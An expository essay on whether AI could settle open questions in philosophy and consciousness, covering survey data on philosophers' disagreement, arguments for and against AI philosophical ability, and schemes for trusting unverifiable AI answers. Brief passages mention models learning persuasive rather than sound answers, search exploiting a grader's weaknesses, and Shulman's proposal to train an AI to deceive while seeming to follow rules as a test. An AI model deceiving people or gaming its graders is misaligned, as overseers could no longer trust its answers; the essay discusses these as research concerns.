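# Using AI to Solve Open Problems in Philosophy and Science, Including Consciousness

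## What makes a problem open, and why AI is proposed for it

An open problem is a question that experts recognise as meaningful but have not settled. Mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Biologists do not know how life began. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what makes an action right, whether people have free will, and how the mind relates to the body.

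These problems may have stayed unsolved for so long because they are too hard for human brains. If so, a more capable mind might do better, and several philosophers have suggested leaving the problems to highly capable AI or to people with enhanced minds. How promising this is depends heavily on whether people can check a machine's answer, and for some open problems they have no agreed way to do so.

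### Verifiable and conceptual questions

A question is verifiable if people can check a proposed answer by proof, calculation, experiment or later events. One example is whether a given chemical causes cancer. The studies may be slow and expensive, but researchers broadly agree on what would settle it.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer, there is no widely accepted method of resolving it, and people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. The last condition excludes hopeless questions, such as how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died.

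Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Whether it is the correct moral theory is a conceptual question. A critic might object that the theory breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that this is a fair objection to the general theory, and that it doesn't apply to a version restricted to finite amounts. Cooper and colleagues build on this kind of agreement, arguing that grading an argument is easier and less contentious than grading a conclusion. They concede that this claim is hard to justify in theory. As evidence, they point out that few of the large debates have ever ended, while both sides of a debate often recognise the same arguments as important, which is why philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments.

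Many problems mix the two. A voting theorist might write down several axioms for a voting rule, such as the requirement that if every voter prefers candidate A to candidate B, the rule must not rank B above A. A proof settles the mathematical question of whether any rule can satisfy all the axioms at once. It is a conceptual question which axioms a fair rule ought to satisfy. If the axioms are inconsistent, the proof shows that at least one must be dropped, but not which one.

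The distinction matters for AI because of how developers train language models, the AI systems that produce text. They first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. As Masley describes it in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*, training compares the model's guess with the token that actually came next and uses the error to make small adjustments to the model's parameters, which he says number over a trillion. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and to reason in steps. Checkable answers help greatly at this stage because a computer can reward the model for getting them right. Cooper and colleagues noted in September 2025 that reasoning models had recently made rapid progress on coding and mathematics, where such feedback exists. Conceptual questions have no answer key, so the reward has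 to depend on somebody's opinion.

Two tools correspond roughly to the two sorts of question. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. If it accepts a proof, readers don't have to trust the proof's author, human or AI, but they still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question. A model judge is a language model that grades the work of people or other models. It is fast and cheap, but its grade is only an opinion. For conceptual questions, that grade can be checked only against the judgments of human experts, which are also opinions.

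### The hard problem of consciousness

The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. The philosopher David Chalmers named it in the 1990s to distinguish it from the many problems about the mind that look difficult in a more ordinary way.

Explaining memory, for example, means finding the mechanism by which a brain stores information and retrieves it later. Explaining attention means finding how the brain selects some signals for further processing and drops others. Explaining how people report their mental states means tracing how an injury to the foot leads a person to say "that hurts". None of this work is finished, but in each case the brain performs a function, and an explanation succeeds when it identifies what performs that function and how.

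Experience does not seem to fit the pattern. Masley gives the example of a doll that says "ouch" when someone presses a button. An engineer can explain the "ouch" completely, and nobody supposes the doll feels anything. An explanation of a person's "ouch" would be vastly more complicated but of the same type, and it would still not be obvious why the person also feels pain.

Plenty of philosophers think this last step is a mistake, and that once science has explained all the jobs there will be nothing left over. Chalmers takes the other side. *On the Problem of Consciousness and the Nature of Philosophy*, an interview with him in Filosofisk supplement, presents him as an opponent of materialism who expects any theory of consciousness to be non-reductive, meaning that it will not explain experience wholly in terms of something else. Experts therefore disagree about both the answer and whether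 there is a question, which makes the problem a severe test for any proposal to hand philosophy to machines. An AI could produce a supposed solution to the hard problem, or a supposed proof that there was none to solve, and people currently have no agreed test for either.

### How little philosophers agree

The best data on what philosophers believe come from the PhilPapers surveys. For the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers around the world and got complete responses from 1,785 (23%). *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results. The figures below are the shares of respondents who accept or lean toward each answer.

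| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 15.9% |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62.4%, no 29.8%, other 7.9% |
| Theory of consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5%, other 22.7% |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6%, other 18.2% |

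A bare majority of respondents accept physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, but no theory of consciousness has the support of more than a third. Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays in a system, identity theorists equate mental states with brain states, dualists hold that experience is something over and above the physical, and panpsychists find consciousness in the basic constituents of matter. Respondents also split three ways on whether character, duties or consequences come first in ethics, with shares that add up to more than 100% because they could endorse several answers.

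The survey has limitations, but they are unlikely to account for the lack of consensus. Three-quarters of those invited did not complete it, and its questions come largely from the analytic tradition of the English-speaking world. Only about 1,000 people answered the question on the hard problem, many of them because they chose to answer extra questions.

The disagreement does not seem to be shrinking quickly. Bourget and Chalmers compared similar departments in 2009 and 2020 and found that the largest shift on any answer was 7.5 percentage points, on a question about what it means to say someone knows something. Among people who took part both times, most shifts were under 2 points. Even so, 41.7% of philosophers say there has been a lot of progress in philosophy, 46.6% say a little, and only 3.8% say none.

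### Why there is not more progress

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers accepts that philosophy has made some progress, but argues that philosophers have converged far less on true answers to their big questions than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. He compares the 23 problems David Hilbert set out for mathematics in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Mathematicians have clearly solved around ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven, while philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's. The comparison is a little unfair because proof was available for Hilbert's problems from the start, but this difference between the fields is more or less Chalmers's point.

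A mathematical proof can reach a surprising conclusion from axioms that nearly everyone accepts. Philosophical arguments for surprising conclusions almost always include a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much else they believe. The opponents then work out a more careful version of their old view, and the two sides continue in what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement". The arguments that persuade nearly everyone tend to show that a view is false. For example, most philosophers accept that knowledge is more than justified true belief, because a person can hold a justified belief that is true only by luck, but they agree much less about what knowledge is.

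Daniel Stoljar rejects the pessimistic reading and defends a "reasonable optimism", the view that there has been progress on all or reasonably many of the big questions. *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, a reply to him, objects that he leaves out the historical record and that some controversies about the mind have remained essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century.

Chalmers considers seven explanations for the lack of convergence. The one philosophers like best is that once someone finds a method that settles a group of philosophical questions, those questions become part of another field, such as physics, logic or psychology. He thinks this is partly right, but it doesn't explain why the relation between mind and body remained an unsettled philosophical question after psychology became a separate field. Another explanation is that there is no objective truth to converge on.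 He has some sympathy for this view about ethics, but little for it about philosophy as a whole. Another is that the parties use the same words in different senses. He thinks this happens a lot in debates on free will, though clarifying the words often leaves a real dispute. Another is that philosophy is too far from any data, but so are mathematics and claims about the very distant past.

The remaining explanations concern people. Academic philosophy may reward disagreement, but Chalmers finds it hard to believe that incentives account for the difference between the human genome project and the mind–body problem. A flaw in human psychology may be responsible, or evolution may never have selected for philosophical ability, though humans can do abstract mathematics, which evolution did not obviously select for either. He concludes that all seven explanations may be partly right, but that even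 together they leave out what is special about philosophical questions.

How much AI could help depends on which explanation matters most. If there is no truth about some part of ethics, no amount of intelligence will find it. If the trouble is ambiguous words, a persistent machine with modest ability could help. If data are missing, experiments would help more than thought. A much better reasoner looks like the natural remedy only if the obstacle is the quality of human reasoning. Chalmers suspects that many of the hardest cases are like this, with answers that an ideal reasoner could know but people do not know yet.

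Philosophers also disagree about whether humans could ever solve these problems. Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen think humans are not smart enough. The strongest form of this view is cognitive closure, which means that a given kind of mind cannot grasp a concept that the answer requires. Van Inwagen argues that the record clearly shows humans are not far above the level needed, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they were just barely at it, so they are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans do seem to be just barely at the level needed for science and mathematics, so the coincidence may not be so strange. He leaves the question open.

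### Handing the work to better minds

The idea of a machine that takes over intellectual work in general goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it remained under their control.

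If "all intellectual activities" includes philosophy, then Good's machine is a better philosopher by definition, but the definition does not show that anyone can build it. Good also thought that its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, so some of the science of the mind would have to come before the machine. Developers of language models have since made a lot of progress without a settled theory of either.

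The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, predicted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task) would do research more efficiently than any human and bring extremely rapid progress in every scientific field. He also discussed ethics, with the qualification "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", which leaves open whether ethics has truths to find.

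In the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom turned this into advice about what to work on now. He argued that a discovery makes information available earlier, so its value is that of having the answer sooner, which may be much less than the value of having it at all. If more capable minds are coming, a philosopher who spends a career on free will may only get us the answer slightly sooner. He suggested putting off some of the eternal questions for a while, leaving them to "our hopefully more competent successors", and working in the meantime to make sure that such successors arrive. He took for granted that the successors could answer the questions and that someone who is good at the old problems would be good at this more urgent work.

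Chalmers writes that if McGinn and van Inwagen are right about human limits, people might still get answers by raising their own intelligence, or by building artificial minds that build better ones in turn. Mark Walker proposes the first option, enhancing philosophers themselves.

Even if such a mind exists, people could reject the premises of its arguments, just as they reject one another's now. The alternative is to take its word for the conclusions. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that philosophers divide their work into ever smaller technical questions, as if they meant to rely on each other's findings, yet scepticism persists about settling a philosophical question on an expert's testimony. There is little reason to expect people to accept a machine's testimony more readily, at least until it had earned a reputation on questions where they could check its answers.

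Nobody has yet shown that a machine meets Good's definition, so the evidence on the proposal is indirect. Controlled tests in which experts grade language models' philosophical arguments come closest to the conceptual questions, but the grades reflect the experts' disagreements. Recorded cases of AI solving problems in mathematics and science are stronger evidence because people could verify the answers. Answers in ethics or on the hard problem are harder to verify, so it is uncertain how far the ability carries over to them. Consciousness research that has already used AI bears directly on that question. Data on fields that have adopted AI help show whether people come to understand more or only publish more, and studies of human enhancement help show whether enhancing people is a possible alternative at all. Surveys and forecasts record what informed people expect, which is weaker evidence,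 particularly when it comes from philosophers, who are split three ways on ethics.

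## Arguments that AI could do better than human thinkers

The claim that AI could do better than human thinkers can mean that it could outperform most of them, outperform the best of them, or settle the questions they argue about. Settling a question is much harder than outperforming people at it. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades, yet nobody has proved whether White can force a win from the starting position. An AI could likewise write better papers on free will than any living philosopher without settling whether people have free will.

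In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers to philosophical questions above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students and professionals. The blogger thinks later models will probably become somewhat better than the best human philosophers, because it would be surprising if anything ruled that out in principle. But human philosophers are very far from agreeing, and the blogger expects the same of such AIs. The essay gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and it gives no date. These are one person's impressions, but it seems right to be less confident that AIs will settle philosophical questions than that they will outperform human philosophers.

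### The argument from speed

A drug trial takes as long as the patients take to respond, however clever its designers are. Philosophy mostly avoids this constraint, which gives Bentham's Bulldog a first reason for optimism:

1. Progress in the empirical sciences requires experiments, which AI can speed up only so far.
2. Progress in philosophy mostly requires thinking, which AI could speed up enormously.
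3. So if AI can do good philosophy at all, it could advance philosophy faster than the empirical sciences.

The blogger's example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take one box leave much richer on average. People who take both reply that the million is already there or it isn't, so the extra $1,000 can only help. The two sides agree about who would leave with more money, so running the experiment wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

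How much faster philosophy could go depends on how much of the work really is thinking. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10% of the work on some question cannot go any faster, and that AI does the rest 1,000 times faster. A ten-year project then takes one year plus about three days, so the total gain is only about 9.9 times. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

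gain = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

where f is the share of the work that stays slow and s is the speed-up on everything else. If only 1% stays slow, the gain is about 91 times. If half stays slow, as it might in a field where researchers have to grow cells or wait for patients, the gain is just under 2. So philosophy could well pull ahead of laboratory science, but the slow share matters far more than whether the machine thinks 1,000 or 10,000 times faster than a person.

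That share is unlikely to be zero. Theories of time have to fit with physics, and many theories of consciousness include claims about brains that somebody has to test on brains. People also need time to read arguments and decide whether they accept the premises. If the aim is for people to understand an answer, not just receive one, human reading speed limits how fast that can happen.

The strongest objection to the argument from speed is that physicists have made more progress than philosophers, even though physicists have to wait for experiments. Experiments are slow, but they eliminate wrong theories. Without them or some substitute, thinking 1,000 times faster might only produce more of what Chalmers calls sophisticated disagreement. A defender can reply that the questions may just need more thought than anyone has given them, since there are only a few thousand professional philosophers,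 each with a few decades to work. That is possible, but it's a separate claim about why philosophy is slow. The argument from speed, as Bentham's Bulldog accepts, is only that progress could be quick if AI were good at philosophy.

### The argument from scale

In *AI for Philosophy*, David Strohmaier (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that large amounts of fairly ordinary work might matter because answering a question in one area of philosophy often requires answers from several others, and sometimes from outside the subject. AI agents can find the relevant claims across all these debates, formalize theories and look for counterexamples on a scale that human specialists cannot match. Strohmaier concludes that AI will drive a significant portion of philosophical research, and that results will improve as people spend more on computing.

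Presentism, the view that only the present exists, illustrates the first premise. Its defenders have to explain how it can be true that Socrates taught Plato if neither exists, which is partly a question about meaning. They also have to reconcile the view with special relativity, in which observers moving relative to one another disagree about which distant events are happening now. Few people are experts on both meaning and relativity. An AI system could write dozens of versions of presentism as sets of axioms. For each version, software could try to construct a situation in which all the axioms hold but some claimed consequence fails. If it succeeds, the consequence doesn't follow from the axioms, and anyone can check the result.

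Strohmaier's argument doesn't require superintelligence, or even better models than AI companies already have. He agrees with sceptics that current models, when asked for a philosophy paper, either produce something underwhelming or need so much guidance that their value is doubtful, and that they tend to dwell on minor technical points. He recently reviewed a computer science paper that he thought was plainly AI-written, and found that it inflated negligible details and put important information in the appendices. But he argues that these weaknesses matter little for testing formal theories in bulk. He thinks models have already shown enough inventiveness in mathematics to do this. He admits that there is still no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. His argument therefore extrapolates from neighbouring fields.

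The obvious objection is that searching for counterexamples works only where they can be checked. Strohmaier grants that the most promising areas are the formal ones, such as decision theory (the theory of rational choice), formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence) and the parts of metaphysics that philosophers have written as axioms. His aim for the rest of philosophy is more modest. AI could work through thousands of possible positions and help establish which can reach a rational equilibrium. This resembles reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

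This reply helps only partly. Even in the formal areas, software cannot check whether a set of axioms captures what presentists believe. Many famous counterexamples in philosophy also rely on people's judgments rather than on logical contradictions. The case of the person with a lucky true belief overturned the old definition of knowledge because nearly everyone who heard it judged that the person didn't know. A machine could invent many such cases, but somebody would still have to judge them. More than one position may also survive all the testing, because a counterexample shows only that some view is false.

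Showing that most versions of a theory fail could still be valuable, because philosophers could then stop defending them. The argument from scale makes it quite plausible that AI will become better than most philosophers, and perhaps better than the best, at formalising and criticising theories. It gives less reason to think that only one theory will be left.

### The argument from evolution

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that philosophical ability may come with general intelligence, as it apparently did in humans:

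1. Humans know some things that they cannot check, including some philosophy.
2. Evolution never selected for philosophical ability. It selected for reproduction, which favoured general intelligence, and philosophical ability came along with that.
3. AI developers are also building general intelligence, and they can aim at clear thinking more directly than evolution did.
4. So AI will probably become good at philosophy, and eventually better than humans.

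The examples for the first premise range from commonplace to disputed. People know that the universe did not appear five minutes ago with false evidence of age, and that stars continue to exist after they leave the observable universe. Most philosophers would add that logical positivism is false. Positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or if observation can bear on its truth. The blogger also claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability.

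The everyday examples matter most. They suggest that people can know things without being able to check them, so a question can be answerable even when no one can check the answer. The Sleeping Beauty problem is much weaker evidence because able philosophers are confident of opposite answers, and they can't all know the answer.

A critic might say that moral facts are facts about what humans would value under ideal conditions, so human insight into ethics wouldn't be evidence about other kinds of mind. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this view can't explain knowledge about questions, such as whether God exists, that don't depend on anybody's attitudes, and that if moral facts did depend on human attitudes, an AI could study those attitudes, which would make its task easier. But the relevant attitudes may be hard to study, because nobody can let a person reflect for a thousand years under ideal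 conditions, and people may disagree about which conditions are ideal.

The most serious objection is that reasoning may only make a thinker's beliefs more consistent. A person who starts from mistaken intuitions and reasons flawlessly can end up with a consistent set of mistaken beliefs. Models do pick up many human intuitions from the text they train on, and current ones agree that pointless intense pain is bad. But that text also contains all the human disagreements. The blogger finds it unclear whether general superintelligence would bring exceptional philosophical ability, and could see it going either way. (Whether some questions require a conscious thinker is a further complication.)

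Another weakness of the analogy is that evolution produced a species that can do philosophy but cannot agree on most of it. If philosophical ability is a side effect of general intelligence, the only known case suggests that it reaches about the human level. To exceed that level, developers would have to aim for philosophical skill directly, which requires some way to tell when a model has it.

*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, discusses some historical evidence that intelligence brings moral insight. It cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has pointed out that very few great scientists and other intellectuals supported Nazi Germany, and that most outstanding researchers quickly left. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. This evidence is weak because the Nazis drove Jewish academics out of their posts from 1933, so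 many of those who left had reasons that had little to do with unusual moral insight. Martin Heidegger, one of the most influential philosophers of the century, also joined the Nazi Party in 1933.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, is more confident that AI will gain this ability. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he argues that sufficiently advanced AI will probably be capable of the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and that the main difficulty will be getting it to do philosophy that way. He reasons, almost by definition, that an AI better than humans at everything would also be better at this. As with Good's machine, this leaves open whether anyone will build such an AI. Carlsmith adds that the ability might arrive later than people need it unless developers invest in it.

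He also aims for AI that does the philosophy humans would endorse, which is not the same as finding the truth, and he thinks that in ethics there may be no objectively correct method. For example, different ways of extending existing moral practice give different verdicts on whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and possibly none of them is uniquely right. An AI could then become better than anyone at predicting what a given group of people would conclude after long reflection. That would be useful, but it would settle the question only for people who reflect in that way.

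### Why AI may be weaker at philosophy

The main argument on the other side starts from the difficulty of telling good philosophy from bad:

1. People usually call a question philosophical when they have no established method for answering it.
2. Developers can train AI most effectively where they have a reliable way to score its attempts.
3. So AI will probably be weaker at philosophy than at mathematics, programming or engineering.

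The first premise is close to a view held by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his writing on AI safety. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions for which they have no other established method. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* similarly identifies the lack of a usable definition of good philosophy as the main obstacle to automating it.

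The conclusion is only comparative, so an AI could still be slightly better than the best philosophers and vastly better than the best engineers. But the argument undermines the hope that developers can simply train a model for philosophical skill. If they reward it for answers that human graders like, it may learn to give persuasive answers, which are not always sound.

Carlsmith thinks this problem may be worse in philosophy than in other fields where evidence is scarce. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2040, but developers can score a model on next month's events and hope that the skill carries over. In ethics, no event shows that an answer was right. People can observe a consensus forming, but they still have to ask whether it is correct.

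Formal work is a partial exception. In 2000, Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no theory of population ethics (the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist) can satisfy a set of plausible conditions. Software can check proofs like this, so a model that is good at mathematics may soon be good at producing them. Choosing conditions that make the proof worth having is harder. As with the voting axioms, philosophers would still have to decide which condition to give up.

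A broader reply is that philosophy is less unusual than the argument assumes. Timothy Williamson, formerly Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, argues that philosophical thought differs much less from other thought than many philosophers suppose. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* considers what this would mean for AI. Williamson counts philosophy, like mathematics, as a science but not a natural science. A philosopher of knowledge studies knowledge, not just the word "knowledge", in the way that an ornithologist studies birds. Progress comes mainly from small contributions by thousands of researchers, not from a few visionaries. If all this is right, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, and many copies could work on different parts of a problem at once.

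Wei Dai disagrees, and the post tentatively agrees with him. In a comment on the post, he points out that logicians have formalised mathematics with logic and set theory. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and favours those with shorter programs. Both are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. He thinks people understand the nature of mathematics and science much better than that of philosophy, and that this helps explain why both humans and AI make faster progress in those two fields.

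Dai is right that philosophy and science differ, but formalisation is probably not the important difference. Scientists made enormous progress for centuries before Ray Solomonoff published his theory in the 1960s, and developers did not need it to train the models that now help with science. They needed a supply of problems with answers they could check. If that is what matters, AI could do worse at philosophy because it gets less feedback there, even if Williamson is right that philosophers and scientists think in much the same way.

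AI might also help to solve the training problem. Bentham's Bulldog expects advanced systems to do a huge amount of intellectual work, some of which could go into finding better ways to train and test AI philosophers. Existing ideas include having each generation of models grade the next, and trusting the ways of reasoning that do best on questions with verifiable answers. This approach risks being circular, as the blogger acknowledges, because people may need to be able to recognise good philosophy before they can tell whether a training scheme produces it.

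### Whether philosophy would lag behind technology

If AI is better at engineering than at philosophy, humanity could acquire a lot of powerful technology without becoming much wiser about how to use it. How likely this is depends partly on whether the two kinds of work require similar abilities, which Williamson and Dai disagree about. It also depends on money, because a company that automates programming or drug discovery can sell the results, but there is no comparable market for a correct theory of free will.

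If AI sped up both technology and philosophy, even a modest difference in their rates of progress would add up. Suppose technology advanced at ten times its present rate and philosophy at five times. After ten years, technology would have made a hundred years' worth of progress at the present rate and philosophy fifty, so philosophy would have fallen further behind despite advancing faster than ever before.

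Companies could have more incentive to work on a philosophical question if it held up something people would pay for, and manipulation may be an example. Carlsmith argues that very capable AIs will be able to predict and influence how people respond to them far better than advertisers or parents can now. Direct brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it's much less clear when emotional rhetoric is. Asking the person won't always settle the question, because the AI may be able to predict that one way of asking would get a yes and another would get a no. A company that wants customers to trust its AI might therefore have a commercial reason to study what counts as manipulation, but it would have much less reason to work on the hard problem of consciousness.

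Carlsmith doesn't think every such lag would be a disaster. People often get philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe, and he argues that humanity needs to take the next few steps well but doesn't need to know the whole path. The danger is greatest when a mistake becomes permanent, and he gives early decisions about global governance and space colonisation as possible examples.

Bostrom's advice to leave some of the eternal questions to more competent successors would also become more complicated if those successors were superhuman engineers for years before they were equally good at philosophy. People who had put off philosophy would then have less of it to draw on while technology was changing fastest.

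### Doubts about what a superintelligence could solve

Some people doubt that even a superintelligence would solve the problems enthusiasts expect it to solve. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, is mostly about practical problems such as climate change and poverty, but some of its reasoning also applies to philosophy.

The chapter argues that intelligence does not lie on a single scale. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities suited to their ways of life, and it makes little sense to ask which is the most intelligent overall. Whether a superintelligence could solve a given problem therefore depends on whether it has the abilities that problem requires. A system with every possible ability to the highest degree might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations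 could take too long to be useful. A more limited system is more realistic, but its designers might leave out an ability that turns out to be essential.

This is a good reason not to assume that an AI that excels at mathematics will excel at ethics, but a weaker reason for pessimism about AI solving open problems in philosophy. The chapter supports its doubts about AI systems largely with work published between 2019 and 2024, and the systems have improved a great deal since. It also shows only that a superintelligence might lack the necessary abilities, not that it would.

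The chapter also argues that problems like climate change persist partly because solving them requires many self-interested parties to change their behaviour, and a cleverer plan doesn't guarantee that they will. This hardly applies to the Riemann hypothesis, where one correct proof would be enough. The hard problem of consciousness is somewhere in between, because nobody has to give up money or power for it to have an answer, but many philosophers would have to accept premises they now reject before they regarded it as settled. The chapter claims that climate change may have no solution that everyone would accept, and the same could be true of consciousness.

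## Proposals for trusting AI answers that cannot be checked

Philosophers might be unable to confirm an AI's theory of consciousness or find a mistake in it. They might still have reason to believe it if they trusted the reasoning behind it. Patients can similarly trust a diagnosis they can't check if they know the doctor has usually been right before. Conceptual questions allow no such track record, so trusting an AI on them requires a substitute.

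### Why good philosophical reasoning is hard to recognise

Metaphilosophy studies what people are doing when they do philosophy. Wei Dai thinks people lack a good theory of this, and he argues in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that without one they have no good way to tell whether an AI is doing philosophy well.

He compares philosophy to a kind of computer described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Unlike an ordinary computer, which prints an answer and stops, this one may keep changing what it has printed. It solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the last version is right, but someone watching it never knows whether the current answer is final. Philosophers also keep revising their views as new arguments appear, with no proof to end the discussion. A model trained to imitate them might match their views for a long time and then settle on a different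 answer that nobody had predicted.

Dai divides the work of a philosopher into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and learning from them in ways that change how the philosopher does the first two. Philosophers can supply grades to train a model on evaluation, but there are few examples of how they come up with new ideas, and what they learn along the way is mostly invisible to others. A computer could then search for the arguments that the model grades highest. Dai allows some chance that this would work, but the search might find arguments that exploit weaknesses in the model's grading, and it would leave out the other two parts of a philosopher's work.

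*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Dai, 2024) compares AI-generated philosophy to the hands that image generators were drawing at the time, often with four or six fingers. Good training examples were scarce for both. But philosophy lacks the advantages that make bad hands easier to fix: anyone can see a sixth finger, developers can take more photographs, and the anatomy of hands is well understood. Dai later added that AI-drawn hands had improved a lot. A commenter objected that the problem is general, since an AI could also produce economic policies that look good but are bad. Dai replied that societies can probably recover from bad economic policies. People also eventually notice the consequences of a bad policy, which may not be true of a mistaken theory of consciousness.

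AI Impacts has proposed that philosophical reasoning is the ability to divide a system into parts that people can study separately. A physicist doesn't need training in psychology, because earlier thinkers found a good way to separate the two subjects. If this account is right, developers could try to write down the procedure people use to make such divisions. They would still need to know when a division is a good one. In physics, the success of the resulting theories is strong evidence. It's much less clear what would show that Chalmers was right to separate the hard problem from questions about memory and attention, which his opponents think was a mistake.

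People may not need a full theory, however, and most proposals for trusting AI philosophers are meant to work without one, though each relies on some other assumption.

### Having each generation grade the next

Bentham's Bulldog suggests starting with human graders and working upwards:

1. Philosophers design tests and grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether the graders agree with the conclusions.
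2. Developers use the grades to improve the AIs until they are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

This "escalating ladder" works only if recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher whose work many people can see is excellent although they could never have written it. One commenter on the essay at Forethought found the general claim not at all obvious. The example may also overstate how well people can judge philosophy, because most people who read Parfit already know his reputation, and new work by an AI would come without one. Recognising good work also has to remain easier than producing it at every level of the ladder. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this might fail at some point, but would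 find an abrupt failure a bit surprising.

Graders would also find it difficult to judge an AI's reasoning separately from whether they agree with its conclusion. The blogger accepts that a sufficiently wrong conclusion is evidence of bad reasoning, so an AI that concluded the Earth was flat should lose marks. But philosophers disagree about whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, so an essay denying it might seem as wrong as a flat-Earth essay to one grader and like common sense to another. Philosophers could reduce this bias by having people with opposite views grade the same essay, but only while humans do the grading.

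Even a small risk at each handover adds up. Suppose each handover has a 95% chance of preserving good standards, independently of the others. The chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a 90% chance over ten handovers, each would have to succeed about 99% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores that a later generation might correct an earlier one's mistake. But a later generation could also reinforce the mistake by giving high marks to AIs that share it, and by then the human philosophers might not be good enough to notice.

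One partial remedy is to have every new AI grader mark a fixed set of arguments that human experts have already rated, such as the set compiled by Cooper and colleagues. Developers would investigate if its marks were very different from the experts', which would catch some drift. But this tests a grader only on work that humans can judge, and the ladder is meant to go beyond that level.

A deeper worry is that philosophical skill might not lead to the truth. Perhaps an ideal utilitarian and an ideal Kantian, who bases ethics on duty, would be equally skilled and never agree. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a person who knows enough biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, so presumably a person with enough philosophical competence can see which moral theories are true. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because biologists have fossils and DNA to examine. If more skill produced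 agreement in ethics, the most skilled philosophers should already agree more than the rest, and it isn't obvious that they do.

### Choosing AIs by their record on verifiable questions

The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan that relies more on known answers, which he set out in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. In outline:

1. Developers write down several sets of rules for good reasoning and train AIs to follow them.
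2. They compare the AIs on questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics, science and forecasting.
3. They choose the rules that do best, and put conceptual questions to AIs that follow them.

The rules could be ordinary ones, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether you would accept the same argument if it helped the other political side. Shulman points out that researchers can measure how well such rules work. He says that only around half of the studies in prestigious journals give the same result when other scientists repeat them. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, and he says those studies' findings hold up about as well as they should. Bentham's Bulldog, who calls this approach "the Carl plan", adds rules that are closer to philosophy, such as how much weight to give intuitions,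 or how far to prefer a simple theory to one that fits the data more closely.

Shulman wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible. A long enough rulebook could list the answer to every test question, so a perfect score would not show whether it works on new questions. He also suggests training an AI to deceive people while appearing to obey the rules, to see whether it succeeds. If the rules are good enough, an AI that argues for something false should fail. For a harder test, he imagines giving an AI only what people knew in 1900 and asking whether it could have forecast quantum mechanics. This would show whether its reasoning works when there is little evidence, as is usually the case in philosophy. Developers would have to make sure that the training data included nothing written after 1900.

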